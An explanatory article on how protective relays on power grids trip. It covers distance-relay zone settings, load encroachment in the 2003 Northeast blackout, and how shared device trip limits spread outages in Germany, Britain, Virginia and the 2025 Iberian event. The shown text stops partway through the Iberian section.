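# Relay settings as misspecified objectives: how protection that works as set can spread a blackout

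## How a protective relay decides, and what counts as a correct operation

A protective relay is a device that measures current, voltage or frequency at one point of a power grid and signals a switch to open when the reading crosses a preset limit. Relays disconnect damaged lines, transformers and generators within a fraction of a second, and no large grid could run without them. In several large blackouts, though, relays spread the outage while operating exactly as set. One was the blackout of August 2003, which hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says of the line trip that set off the main cascade, "The relay operated as it was designed to do." It also concludes that relays of this kind accelerated the blackout's spread.

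### Faults, breakers and settings

A fault is a short circuit on the network. Lightning, a tree or an animal creates a path for current outside its normal route, so the current rises sharply and the voltage near the fault drops. If the fault lasts, it damages equipment and can disrupt distant generators. Circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt fault current, have to disconnect the line at each end.

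The relay receives scaled-down copies of the line's voltage and current from measuring transformers and tests them against its limits. If a limit is crossed, the relay signals the breaker to open, and the breaker interrupts the current. Engineers call this disconnection a trip.

All this happens too fast for a person to take part. Horowitz, Phadke and Niemira (2014) note in the textbook *Power System Relaying* that relays often have to respond within a few milliseconds. They write that protection should diagnose the trouble correctly, respond quickly and disturb the power system as little as possible. An engineer has to make the judgements beforehand, when working out the relay's settings, which are the limits and time delays that determine when it trips. The engineer works from a model of the grid and a list of expected conditions, perhaps years before the setting matters.

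### From voltage and current to a trip

The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, also known as an impedance relay. It relies on the fact that a line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, grows with its length. A relay at one end of the line measures the voltage V and the current I there and divides one by the other:

Z = V / I

The result, in ohms, is the apparent impedance. It has two components, resistance (R) and reactance (X). On a power line, reactance comes mainly from the magnetic field around the conductors. Engineers plot the two components as a point, with R on the horizontal axis and X on the vertical.

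An invented 345-kilovolt line has an impedance of 40 ohms and a voltage of about 199 kilovolts between each conductor and ground. With 1,000 amperes of ordinary load, the apparent impedance is 199 ohms, and its point on the impedance plane lies far to the right because load is mostly resistive. If a solid short circuit occurs halfway along the line, only 20 ohms of conductor lie between the relay and the fault, so the ratio of V to I falls to 20 ohms, however strong or weak the generators behind the relay are. The point moves closer to the origin and lies almost straight above it, because a line's impedance is mostly reactance.

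The relay compares this point with a region the engineer has chosen to represent faults. On many relays, the region is a circle through the origin. If the point falls inside the region, a timer starts. If the point is still inside when the delay runs out, the relay trips the line. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) represents the decision as a variable that equals 1 if the measured quantity lies in the zone of operation and 0 otherwise.

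The relay needs a region, and not just one value, because real faults have resistance of their own and draw current from both ends of the line. For a fault between two of the three conductors, Taylor and Domínguez-García (2025), in *Geometry of Distance Protection*, derive an expression that simplifies to:

Z = m × Z_line + (R_F / 2) × (1 + I_remote / I_local)

Here m is the fraction of the line between the relay and the fault, R_F is the fault's resistance, and I_local and I_remote are the currents that feed the fault from the relay's end and the far end. If R_F is zero, the second term vanishes and Z divided by Z_line gives the location. If R_F is 10 ohms and the far end supplies three times as much current as the relay's end, the second term adds 20 ohms. The relay measures neither R_F nor I_remote. When the two currents are out of phase, the second term also shifts the reactance, and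 the fault appears nearer or farther than it is.

### Why backup reaches into other lines

Because of these errors, a relay at one end of a line cannot reliably tell a fault just inside the far end from a fault just beyond it. Engineers therefore put three elements in one device, each with a longer reach and a longer delay than the one before. Practice varies, and the figures below combine the Task Force's description with the conventional values in *Adaptive Zone-2 Distance Protection Scheme for Multi-Terminal Line Connecting Wind Farm* (2018).

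| Element | Typical reach | Typical delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 80 to 90 percent of the line | none | clear faults that are certainly on this line |
| Zone 2 | the whole line and up to half of the next | about 0.3 seconds | clear faults near the far end |
| Zone 3 | well into or past the next line | 1 to 2 seconds | backup if protection elsewhere fails |

Suppose a fault occurs close to the far end of the line. The relay at that end trips immediately on zone 1. The relay at the near end waits for its zone 2 delay, still detects the fault, and trips too. If the fault had been just past the far substation, the next line's relay would have cleared it during the delay and the near relay would have reset.

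Zone 3 is a backup for when the next line's relay, battery or breaker fails. A relay in a different substation shares none of that equipment, so it can still act, but it disconnects a healthy line to cut off the faulty one. In North America, zone 3 typically covers all of the relay's own line and more than the full length of the longest line leaving the far substation, according to *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), an order of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid.

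Current from other lines makes the necessary reach even longer. Suppose the next line in the invented example has an impedance of 50 ohms, so that a fault at its far end is 90 ohms from the relay. If other lines join at the substation in between and feed in as much current as the first line carries, the voltage drop along the second line doubles, and the relay measures 40 + 2 × 50 = 140 ohms. To cover that fault, an engineer has to set zone 3 at 140 ohms.

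### Dependability and security

Protection engineers call the two qualities of a good relay dependability and security. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, describe dependability as always clearing a fault on the protected element, and security as never operating wrongly when no such fault has occurred. A larger region or a shorter delay makes a relay more dependable but less secure. A smaller region makes it more secure, but the relay then misses some faults, such as the short circuits described in *Estimation of High Impedance Fault Location in Electrical Transmission Lines* (2020), which have so much resistance that the reading never enters the protection zone.

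One option in the rule that FERC approved in 2010 forbids a relay to trip at or below 150 percent of a line's highest seasonal rating, calculated at 85 percent of normal voltage and with an angle of 30 degrees between voltage and current. If the invented line's rating is 2,000 amperes, the relay must not trip at 3,000 amperes, which corresponds to about 56 ohms. A circle that reaches 140 ohms along the line's own angle (say 85 degrees) extends to about 80 ohms in the direction of that load, so the relay would trip. The largest circle that satisfies the rule reaches about 98 ohms, too short to detect the fault that requires 140. With only this circle and these two measurements, the relay cannot both detect that fault and comply with the rule. Engineers can ease the problem with a region of a different shape, or with duplicate protection at the next substation.

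The same choice arises in schemes where relays at both ends of a line communicate. In the blocking type, a relay trips unless the relay at the other end signals that the fault is outside the line. If the channel fails, the relays still clear every fault on the line, but they may also trip the line for a fault outside it. In the permissive type, a relay needs a signal from the other end before it trips, so a failed channel reduces dependability because the relay may not trip for a fault on the line.

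According to Taylor and Domínguez-García, the conflict would disappear if the measurements that a fault could produce never overlapped with those that normal operation could produce. In theory, the relay would then never receive an ambiguous reading. They propose that inverters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, inject small extra currents to separate the two sets of measurements. If the sets do overlap, the engineer has to choose in advance which mistake to risk.

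Traditional distance protection checks only whether a reading matches a fault, not whether it would also match a healthy line. Taylor and Domínguez-García explain that engineers saw no need for the second check because a healthy line is unlikely to look faulted. That seems reasonable for a region about as long as one line. Zone 3 is much larger, and heavy load at low voltage can bring a healthy line's reading inside it. This condition, called load encroachment, caused the critical trip of 2003.

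### What lies outside the measurement

A distance relay of this kind uses only local voltage, local current and a clock. It does not measure whether neighbouring lines are already out of service, whether generators are near their limits, or whether operators are about to relieve an overload. It also does not calculate the effect of its own trip. When a line opens, the power it was carrying shifts to the remaining lines. Tripping for a real fault is justified despite this shift. When the line is healthy but heavily loaded, the trip removes capacity when the grid has the least to spare, and relays on the next lines then apply their own local tests to higher currents. This can start a cascade, a sequence of disconnections in which each one makes the next more likely.

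*Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000) distinguishes primary and backup protection, which protect individual elements, from special protection systems, which protect the grid as a whole. Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers when frequency or voltage falls too low, is a form of special protection. Engineers coordinate ordinary relays only in a narrower sense, by setting distances and delays so that the relay nearest a fault operates first. The Task Force judged that the line, generator and load-shedding settings in the Northeast in 2003 did not form a coordinated defence against a cascade, "nor were they intended to do so".

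### Misoperations, hidden failures and operations as set

In North America, "correct" has a regulatory meaning. PRC-004-6, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, is a binding reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in force since April 2021. It defines a misoperation as any failure of a composite protection system to "operate as intended for protection purposes". A composite protection system is all the protection belonging to one element, such as a line or a transformer, excluding backup from elsewhere. The six categories of misoperation are failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping unnecessarily, each either during a fault or without one. After a breaker operates, its owner has 120 days to determine whether its protection misoperated. After identifying the cause of a misoperation, the owner has 60 days to produce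 a corrective plan or explain why it will take no further action. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, still uses NERC's definition of a misoperation.

In the standard's worked examples, the amount of equipment disconnected has little bearing on whether a relay operated correctly. In one example, the protection of a substation's busbar (the common conductor to which its lines connect) fails during a fault, and remote relays then trip every line into the substation. The standard counts one misoperation, the failure of the busbar protection, and treats the remote relays' trips as correct backup operations.

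Another example concerns a power swing, the oscillation of power flow that follows a disturbance while generators settle into a new balance. A distance relay that trips on a swing from which the grid would have recovered has misoperated if its swing-blocking function was switched on and should have prevented the trip. The example does not cover a relay without that function. The category of unnecessary trips without a fault could be read to include it, and FERC wrote that relays in 2003 "operated unnecessarily" although they followed their settings. In practice, the classification depends largely on the relay's owner, who reviews each operation against what it intended the protection to do. Neither the definition nor the examples use the effect on the wider grid as the test.

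An operation as set, meaning a trip that follows the relay's settings exactly, can still be a misoperation. One of the standard's examples is a capacitor bank that trips when switched on because of an error in its relay's settings. So finding that a relay followed its settings does not by itself show that the protection operated correctly.

Surachet Tamronglak's original definition, which Elizondo de la Garza quotes, describes a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly remove equipment as a direct consequence of some other switching event. The defect has no effect until that event. In an older distance relay, the zone 3 trip circuit has two contacts in series, one that closes when the reading enters the zone and one that closes when the timer runs out. If the timer contact sticks shut, the relay behaves normally until a distant fault closes the zone contact. The relay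 then trips immediately, without leaving time for the nearer relay to act. A zone 1 contact that stuck shut would trip the line at once, so that defect could not stay hidden.

Meyur represents a hidden failure as an enlarged zone of operation, in which the relay trips for every reading in its proper region and for some outside it. Digital relays have removed some of these defects because they have no mechanical timers and can test parts of themselves. But Barnes and colleagues point out that those self-tests cannot show whether the settings are valid, and that technicians sometimes introduce a hidden failure by not restoring the original settings after maintenance.

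The terms overlap in the literature. Barnes and colleagues treat hidden failures as mostly synonymous with misoperations, and Elizondo de la Garza counts outdated settings among the defects underlying hidden failures. Under that broader definition, a relay that follows an outdated setting perfectly has a hidden failure. Tamronglak analyzed failed hardware, and that narrower sense is more useful for studying blackouts because it distinguishes a broken device from a working one with a poor setting.

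### Three questions for any trip

Investigators can usually use disturbance recorders and the relay's own logs to determine whether it followed its setting. They compare the recorded voltage and current with the limit and delay set in the relay. If the relay did not act as those settings required, they look for a hidden failure or some other fault in the equipment.

A setting is compliant if it meets the standard, grid code or company practice that applied on the day. On the invented line, a zone 3 reach of 140 ohms would break the 2010 option described above and a reach of 95 ohms would meet it, though both relays might be working properly. Sometimes no rule covers the setting.

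Designers and operators want protection as a whole to clear faults, prevent damage to equipment and keep as many customers supplied as possible. To judge whether a rule served that purpose, investigators have to simulate what the grid would have done if the equipment had stayed connected. The result is an estimate, and it is less certain than anything in a relay's log. The Task Force warned that the events of 2003 were so complex that its explanations might never be completely proved.

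## The August 2003 blackout: relays that read overload as a short circuit

### The same power at a lower voltage

A distance relay's reading moves closer to its trip region when the voltage falls or the current rises. Suppose a hypothetical 345-kilovolt line carries 1,500 megavolt-amperes (MVA). This unit combines real power, which does useful work, with reactive power, which maintains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers. The current lags the voltage by 30 degrees. This lag, called the load angle, grows with the share of reactive power. The relay's zone 3 circle extends 110 ohms along the line's angle of 85 degrees.

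The circle passes through the origin, so its reach shrinks with the cosine of the angle away from that direction. The load's angle is 55 degrees away, and the limit there is:

110 × cos 55° = 63 ohms

The reading follows from the power flow. If V is the voltage between conductors and S is the power in MVA, each conductor has a voltage to ground of V/√3 and carries a current of S/(√3 × V). Dividing the voltage by the current gives:

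Z = V² / S

| Voltage | Current | Apparent impedance | Inside the 63-ohm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2,510 amperes | 79 ohms | no |
| 90 percent | 2,790 amperes | 64 ohms | no, by about 1 ohm |
| 85 percent | 2,950 amperes | 57 ohms | yes |

The line carries the same power in every row, so it needs more current at lower voltage, and the impedance falls with the square of the voltage. The reading crosses the limit at about 89 percent of normal voltage. If it stays inside throughout the zone 3 delay, the relay trips a healthy line. A solid short circuit 57 ohms away would put the point at 85 degrees, far from the load's 30 degrees. But a plain circular element tests only whether the point is inside the circle, and both points are inside it.

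Reactive power makes a trip even more likely. At a load angle of 45 degrees the circle reaches 84 ohms, so 1,500 MVA would trip the line even at full voltage. The line would then deliver only about 1,060 megawatts of real power, compared with 1,300 megawatts at 30 degrees. NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays* (2005) reports that some lines do run at 45 degrees, and that voltages of 85 percent and angles of about 30 degrees occurred on 14 August 2003, when the grid was under extreme stress but not yet cascading.

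### Northern Ohio before 16:05

The utility FirstEnergy operated the transmission lines around Cleveland and Akron. That day, large but normal flows were crossing its system from power stations to the south and west towards northern Ohio, Michigan and Ontario. At 13:31 a generating unit, Eastlake 5, tripped. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without the operators knowing.

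Three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines then touched trees that had grown too close to the conductors: Chamberlin-Harding at 15:05, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32 and Star-South Canton at 15:42. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that these lines were carrying less than their rated load. The relays correctly disconnected the lines because the short circuits were real.

Each line loss pushed more current through the remaining lines, and the voltage fell. According to NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the 345-kilovolt voltage at the Star substation dropped below 90 percent only after the Star-South Canton line was lost. Power also moved onto the weaker 138-kilovolt network, where seven lines tripped and stayed out between 15:39 and 15:59. Some of them had sagged into wires below.

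At 15:59 the West Akron substation lost all its remaining 138-kilovolt lines at once. So many lines were out that power had begun to flow backwards through one of its transformers, and a relay signalled the transformer's breaker to open. Investigators believe the breaker responded too slowly. The backup protection for a stuck breaker then opened the five lines still connected to the substation. Unlike the trips that followed a few minutes later, this one probably involved an equipment malfunction.

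About 600 megawatts of customer load in and around Akron went off during this local collapse. One 138-kilovolt line, Dale-West Canton, kept carrying 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating until it tripped at 16:05:55.

### What the relay at Sammis measured

The Sammis-Star line, from the Sammis generating station to the Star substation, completed the last 345-kilovolt path from southeastern into northern Ohio. When Dale-West Canton opened, part of its load shifted onto this line. The flow reached 130 percent of the line's emergency rating, according to NERC, and the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. There was no fault or major power swing. At 16:05:57 the zone 3 relay at the Sammis end tripped the line.

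The two-second gap between the trips is consistent with the usual zone 3 delay. The relay's reading had moved gradually towards the circle as outages accumulated that afternoon, and the loss of Dale-West Canton probably moved it inside.

The reading can be estimated roughly from the line's rating and voltage. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA for the line, while the neighbouring utility AEP and the two regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA, so 130 percent could mean 1,700 or 1,400 MVA. Those flows correspond to 57 and 69 ohms at 90 percent voltage, and to 70 and 85 ohms at full voltage. The voltage at Sammis was probably higher than at Star, because generators support the voltage near them. The reading was therefore somewhere in the range of the invented example, and the high reactive flow would have turned it towards the part of the circle that reaches furthest.

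The circle was large because engineers had set the relay to detect a short circuit on the 138-kilovolt side of a transformer at Star, in case a breaker there failed to open. Such a fault is electrically distant because the transformer's impedance adds to the line's. The Task Force concluded that the relay could no longer distinguish a remote short circuit on all three conductors from exceptionally heavy load.

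The trip was not needed to keep the line from sagging into a tree, as the earlier lines had, because its emergency rating reflected the limits of substation equipment and not the heating of the conductors. The line also stayed out of service. Breakers often reclose automatically after a trip, because most faults on overhead lines are temporary, but the protection did not attempt this after a backup trip.

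Investigators date the uncontrolled spread from this moment, 16:05:57, which the Task Force calls the last point at which anyone could have averted a cascade of line trips. Until then, operators could still have relieved the overload by disconnecting customers. Afterwards, in NERC's judgement, only automatic systems could have acted in time. The grid itself remained stable for several minutes more, so this judgement rests on how quickly people could act and what equipment was installed.

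### From Ohio to the edge of Ontario in under five minutes

With the Sammis-Star line open, power could reach northern Ohio by only three routes: from Pennsylvania along the south shore of Lake Erie, from southwestern Ohio, and through Michigan and Ontario. Each later trip added load to the remaining routes within moments.

| Time | 345-kilovolt lines lost | Where the power went |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | southeastern Michigan, which had been importing 150 megawatts from northern Ohio, begins to export 200 megawatts to it |
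| 16:08:59 | Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum | more load shifts to western Ohio |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central | the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 megawatts |
| 16:10:36.2 to 16:10:36.8 | Argenta-Battle Creek, Argenta-Tompkins, Battle Creek-Oneida | the paths from west to east across southern Michigan close |
| 16:10:38.2 to 16:10:38.4 | Hampton-Pontiac, Thetford-Jewell | Detroit loses its remaining links to the north and west |
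| 16:10:38.6 | Perry-Ashtabula | all outside supply for Detroit, Cleveland and Akron now has to come through Ontario |

For three minutes after Sammis-Star opened, the grid rebalanced after each loss. The next two 345-kilovolt lines tripped within about eight seconds of each other. Voltage on East Lima-Fostoria Central had fallen to 80 percent when its zone 3 relay tripped it, which set off power swings that reached New York. Several power stations in Michigan and Ohio then tripped or cut output, removing about 940 megawatts of generation. After a 90-second pause, six 345-kilovolt lines opened in 2.4 seconds.

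Besides Sammis-Star, the Task Force counts thirteen important 345- and 138-kilovolt lines that tripped on zone 3 or similar elements between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6. It says that all these relays operated according to their settings, in response to overloads and not to true faults. For at least one of the lines, Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum, the zone 3 relay was only part of the reason for its loss. That line first tripped on a short circuit to ground, reclosed and tripped twice more, once on zone 3, and then opened for good on another ground fault.

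Several of the relays in Michigan were zone 2 elements. Their owners had set them to overreach the line by more than 200 percent, as backup for a failed breaker, with no intentional delay. This gave them the reach of zone 3 and nearly the speed of zone 1, which helps explain how three lines there could open in 0.6 seconds.

The investigators' accounts differ on how heavily loaded the Michigan lines were. The Task Force writes that the relays tripped after each line overloaded. In NERC's simulation, the two Ohio lines lost just after Sammis-Star were also overloaded, but the lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north were below the overload level when they tripped. If the simulation is right, low voltage and the growing power swings did more than heavy load to bring the Michigan relays' readings inside the circle. A relay set to tolerate a line's full rated current at normal voltage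 may still trip at a much smaller current when the voltage collapses.

At 16:10:39 a surge of 3,700 megawatts entered Michigan from Ontario. It had travelled from Pennsylvania through New York and around the north side of Lake Erie. Moments later the flow reversed, swinging by 5,800 megawatts within one second. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped, and by 16:10:45 the Northeast and eastern Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The separated area had been importing power and now had too little generation of its own. It broke into smaller islands, most of which went dark.

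Farther away, the swings in voltage and current were milder, and eventually they no longer pushed relays' readings into the range that trips them. Densely connected high-voltage networks to the south and west also absorbed much of the disturbance. Parts of the Northeast, including most of New England, kept power because their generation and load happened to balance, with help from automatic load shedding.

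By 16:13, seven minutes after the Sammis-Star trip, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The Task Force puts the affected load at 61,800 megawatts and NERC at more than 70,000, in an area of about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Why it spread, and why it began

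The Task Force gives three reasons why the outage spread beyond Ohio. The loss of Sammis-Star, when the network had already lost other lines and had weak voltages, triggered many of the later trips. Zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with similar settings, then disconnected key lines so fast that the outage spread farther and sooner. The settings on lines, generators and automatic load shedding in the Northeast "may not be entirely appropriate", and their owners had not coordinated them to limit a cascade.

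Cleveland is an example of the weak coordination. Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, load-shedding relays there disconnected about 1,750 megawatts of customer load because the frequency was falling. They were responding to a real shortage, but line relays had already cut the area off from most of its outside supply, and generators were tripping on their own limits. Local generation still could not supply the remaining load, and the frequency continued to drop.

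The evidence is stronger for the early part of this account than for the later part. When the Task Force published its report, its simulations covered events up to 16:10:40, including the zone 3 trips. Three months later, NERC's simulations had reached 16:11:00. The explanations of events after those times were the investigators' best hypotheses.

None of this explains how the trouble started. NERC restricts the word "cause" to conditions without which the blackout would not have happened, and which together were enough to produce it. Its list consists of three groups of human and organizational failures:

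- FirstEnergy's staff did not know the state of their own system. The computer support staff learned of a server failure at 14:54 and restarted the system, but they neither checked that the alarms worked again nor told the operators. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected that the alarms had failed.
- FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its 345-kilovolt lines.
- The regional coordinators did not give effective help. One of them, PJM, noticed a possible overload on Sammis-Star as early as 15:48, but it had no effective procedure for handling the problem jointly with MISO, the coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy's area.

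NERC puts the effects of zone 3 relays in a separate list of "other deficiencies" that called for further study. The Task Force similarly holds that the relays in Ohio and Michigan did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it.

This division works well for the thirteen later trips. It works less well for Sammis-Star, because NERC treats that trip as the point where causes end and consequences begin, and a zone 3 relay produced it. Like the trees, the relay's setting was in place before 14 August, and a smaller reach might also have broken the chain. In NERC's favour, the line was already far above its emergency rating, and nobody can say how long it would have lasted. NERC also says that the causes were people's decisions and omissions, and that blaming a tree for touching a line "serves no useful purpose". By the same reasoning, an inquiry into the Sammis-Star trip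 should look beyond the relay to the engineers who chose its reach and the reviewers who accepted it.

### Three questions about Sammis-Star

Both investigations conclude that the relay operated as set. The trip can be explained without a stuck contact or a setting entered incorrectly, so it was not a hidden failure in the narrow sense.

It is harder to decide whether the setting was compliant, because the rules of the time were loose. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2005) reproduces two guides from a planning standard that NERC replaced in April 2005. Under the first, protection settings should not normally limit the use of the transmission system. Under the second, owners should avoid, where possible, zone 3 settings that were "overly sensitive to overload or depressed voltage conditions", but the guide included no figure. Compliance with reliability rules was also voluntary.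 Many regions in the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, which suggests that engineers knew of the danger. Still, an owner who needed a long reach to cover a failed breaker could have argued that the second guide allowed the setting. The 150 percent margin that NERC adopted afterwards would almost certainly have ruled it out.

There was no fault for the trip to clear. The trip did relieve overloaded substation equipment, but zone 3 was there as backup for short circuits. NERC later described a general consensus that operators should decide whether to open an overloaded line in an emergency. The trip also removed a major supply route when northern Ohio most needed it.

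Judging whether the trip did more harm than good also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The best evidence is that the grid did not become unstable until at least 16:10:38, after more than a dozen such trips, and that the Dale-West Canton line had carried its heavy overload for 20 minutes. The Task Force infers that slower line losses might have left time to shed load, but adds that even sophisticated modelling could not predict how long each line would have held, because that depended on the wind, the load and the clearance under every span.

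## Many devices with the same limit: Germany, Great Britain, data centres and Iberia

In August 2003, each zone 3 relay had a reach that an engineer had chosen for one particular line. For much of the equipment connected to power grids since then, a national rule or a manufacturer's default sets the same limit for a whole class of devices, such as solar inverters or the backup supplies of computers. One device tripping at this limit has no noticeable effect on the grid, but when thousands reach it together, the grid can lose as much power as several large stations produce.

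Suppose device i carries power P_i and disconnects when the grid's frequency f rises above its limit f_i. The total power lost is:

P_lost(f) = sum of P_i over all devices with f_i < f

If the limits are spread out, the total generation lost grows gradually as the frequency rises, but if they are all the same, all of it disconnects at once. Losing generation lowers the frequency, so solar plants that disconnect at a high frequency push it in the right direction, though perhaps much too far. Generators that disconnect because the frequency is falling make it fall faster, which brings other devices to their limits.

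### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generation exceeds consumption. In the mid-2000s, German connection rules required solar inverters on low-voltage networks to disconnect at once if the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This was sensible when Germany had little solar power. A frequency that high is rare and means the grid has too much generation, so disconnecting a few megawatts of solar would help slightly. The rule also made it less likely that rooftop panels would keep a disconnected street live while repair crews worked on it.

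By the end of 2010 Germany had more than 17,000 megawatts of solar capacity, most of it on low-voltage networks. Continental Europe held about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace two very large power stations. On a sunny day, a brief rise to 50.2 hertz could have disconnected far more generation than this reserve could replace, and the frequency would then have dropped steeply. A larger rise had already happened in November 2006, when the European grid split into three areas and the frequency in the north-eastern one went above 51 hertz. No solar plant was running then, because it was about ten at night.

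A new German rule replaced the single limit with a slope. Above 50.2 hertz, an inverter now reduces its output by 40 percent for each further hertz, so at 50.7 hertz its output is down by a fifth. It disconnects completely only at 51.5 hertz. In 2012 the government issued a System Stability Ordinance that required more than 300,000 existing solar installations to be retrofitted. Where inverters could not follow the slope, technicians gave different units different limits, which also spreads the loss over a range of frequencies. The old rule never caused a blackout, and engineers found the danger by adding up the capacity subject to it.

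### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Small generators on local networks have protection against islanding, which occurs when a generator keeps feeding a piece of network that has been cut off from the main grid. Local generation rarely matches local demand, so the frequency in an island usually drifts quickly. Many British generators therefore disconnected if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 hertz per second. Others used a test called vector shift, which detects a sudden jump in the voltage angle. But the frequency of the whole grid also changes quickly when a large power station trips, and a short circuit can shift the voltage angle over a wide area. These events can look the same as islanding at a single generator's terminals.

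At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London, and the line's protection cleared the fault correctly. National Grid ESO, then the British system operator, reconstructed what followed in its technical report of September 2019. The disturbance tripped about 150 megawatts of small generation on vector shift. The Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas-fired power station tripped, removing another 244 megawatts. The frequency then fell fast enough to trip about 350 megawatts more of small generation on the rate-of-change test. When Little Barford's two gas turbines also stopped, the total loss reached 1,878 megawatts, but the system had only about 1,000 megawatts of reserve. The frequency dropped to 48.8 hertz, and automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers for up to 45 minutes.

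The islanding protection accounted for about 500 megawatts, just over a quarter of the loss. The other 1,378 megawatts would still have exceeded the reserve, so it is hard to argue that this protection alone caused the blackout. But it disconnected generators while the frequency was already falling, which made it fall further. A national programme has since moved small generators to a limit of 1 hertz per second with a half-second delay and removed the vector shift test.

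### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

A shared limit can also disconnect customers. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. The line's breakers reclosed automatically several times, and each time the damaged line short-circuited again. NERC's *Incident Review* of January 2025 reports six faults in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each one, but the voltage in the area dipped every time.

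Data centres protect their computers with batteries and power electronics that take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid afterwards. Many of these systems also count the dips and, after three within a minute, keep the computers on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. For one building this is a reasonable precaution, since repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply. That evening, about 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid at almost the same time.

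The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60. The voltage rose to about 107 percent of normal, and operators brought it down by switching out capacitors. No other customers lost power. NERC was concerned about growth, because a future loss several times as large could do serious harm, and planners had not been studying the loss of so much load at once. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how grid owners should model, test and connect large loads, and asked for responses by early 2026. ERCOT, the grid operator in Texas, proposed a rule in 2025 that would require large electronic loads to stay connected through specified voltage dips.

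### Reactive power and the Spanish rules

A much larger blackout occurred on 28 April 2025, when all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoration took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators, published the *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026. The version presented to the press describes the event as the first European blackout due to overvoltage.

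Reactive power is the part of the power flow that maintains electric and magnetic fields. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils and capacitors take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle of alternating current. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to balance it locally.

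A transmission line does both. Its conductors act as capacitors, with an effect that depends on the voltage V, and as coils, with an effect that depends on the current I. The net amount it produces is:

Q = B × V² − 3 × X × I²

Here B describes the line's capacitance and X is its reactance. Suppose a 400-kilovolt line has a reactance of 60 ohms and its capacitance produces 120 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). At 1,000 amperes, or about 690 megawatts, its coil effect absorbs 180 Mvar, so the line absorbs a net 60 Mvar. At 500 amperes, the coil effect absorbs only 45 Mvar, so the line produces a net 75 Mvar. The surplus reactive power from a lightly loaded line raises the voltage.

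Large conventional power stations in Spain had to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage near a target. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to real power. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar while generating 100 megawatts absorbs 10 Mvar at 50 megawatts and none after it trips, regardless of the voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that almost every other grid with a large share of renewables gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. It adds that a grid can run this way if enough other equipment controls the voltage.

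This rule made overvoltage trips self-reinforcing. When a solar plant in the south trips on high voltage, it stops absorbing reactive power. The lines that took its output north then carry less power, so they absorb less reactive power too. Both effects raise the voltage and bring the next plant closer to its limit.

Spanish rules left plants little margin below that limit. Elsewhere in Europe, the normal range of a 400-kilovolt grid ends at 420 kilovolts. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish regulations allowed the grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they were commissioned. An owner could therefore comply fully with a disconnection limit equal to the highest permitted operating voltage, or about 1 percent above it.

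Spain's grid operator disputes that the rules called for such tight settings. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) points out that these figures are minimum requirements, so a plant does not have to trip at 435.01 kilovolts. Measurement errors alone call for a margin, typically above 2 percent, and a time delay. A 2 percent margin would put the trip setting at about 444 kilovolts. EPRI's presentation on the blackout (2025) gives roughly that voltage, sustained for about a second, as the typical trip setting for inverter-based plants on Spain's 400-kilovolt grid. Many owners may therefore have allowed the margin Red Eléctrica describes, though the first plants to trip did so well below 444 kilovolts.

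### Ninety seconds on 28 April

Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid during two periods in the half hour before the collapse. The first, from 12:03, probably came from a control fault at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. The second, from 12:19, was a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those of eastern Europe. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, and both measures left the lines more lightly loaded.

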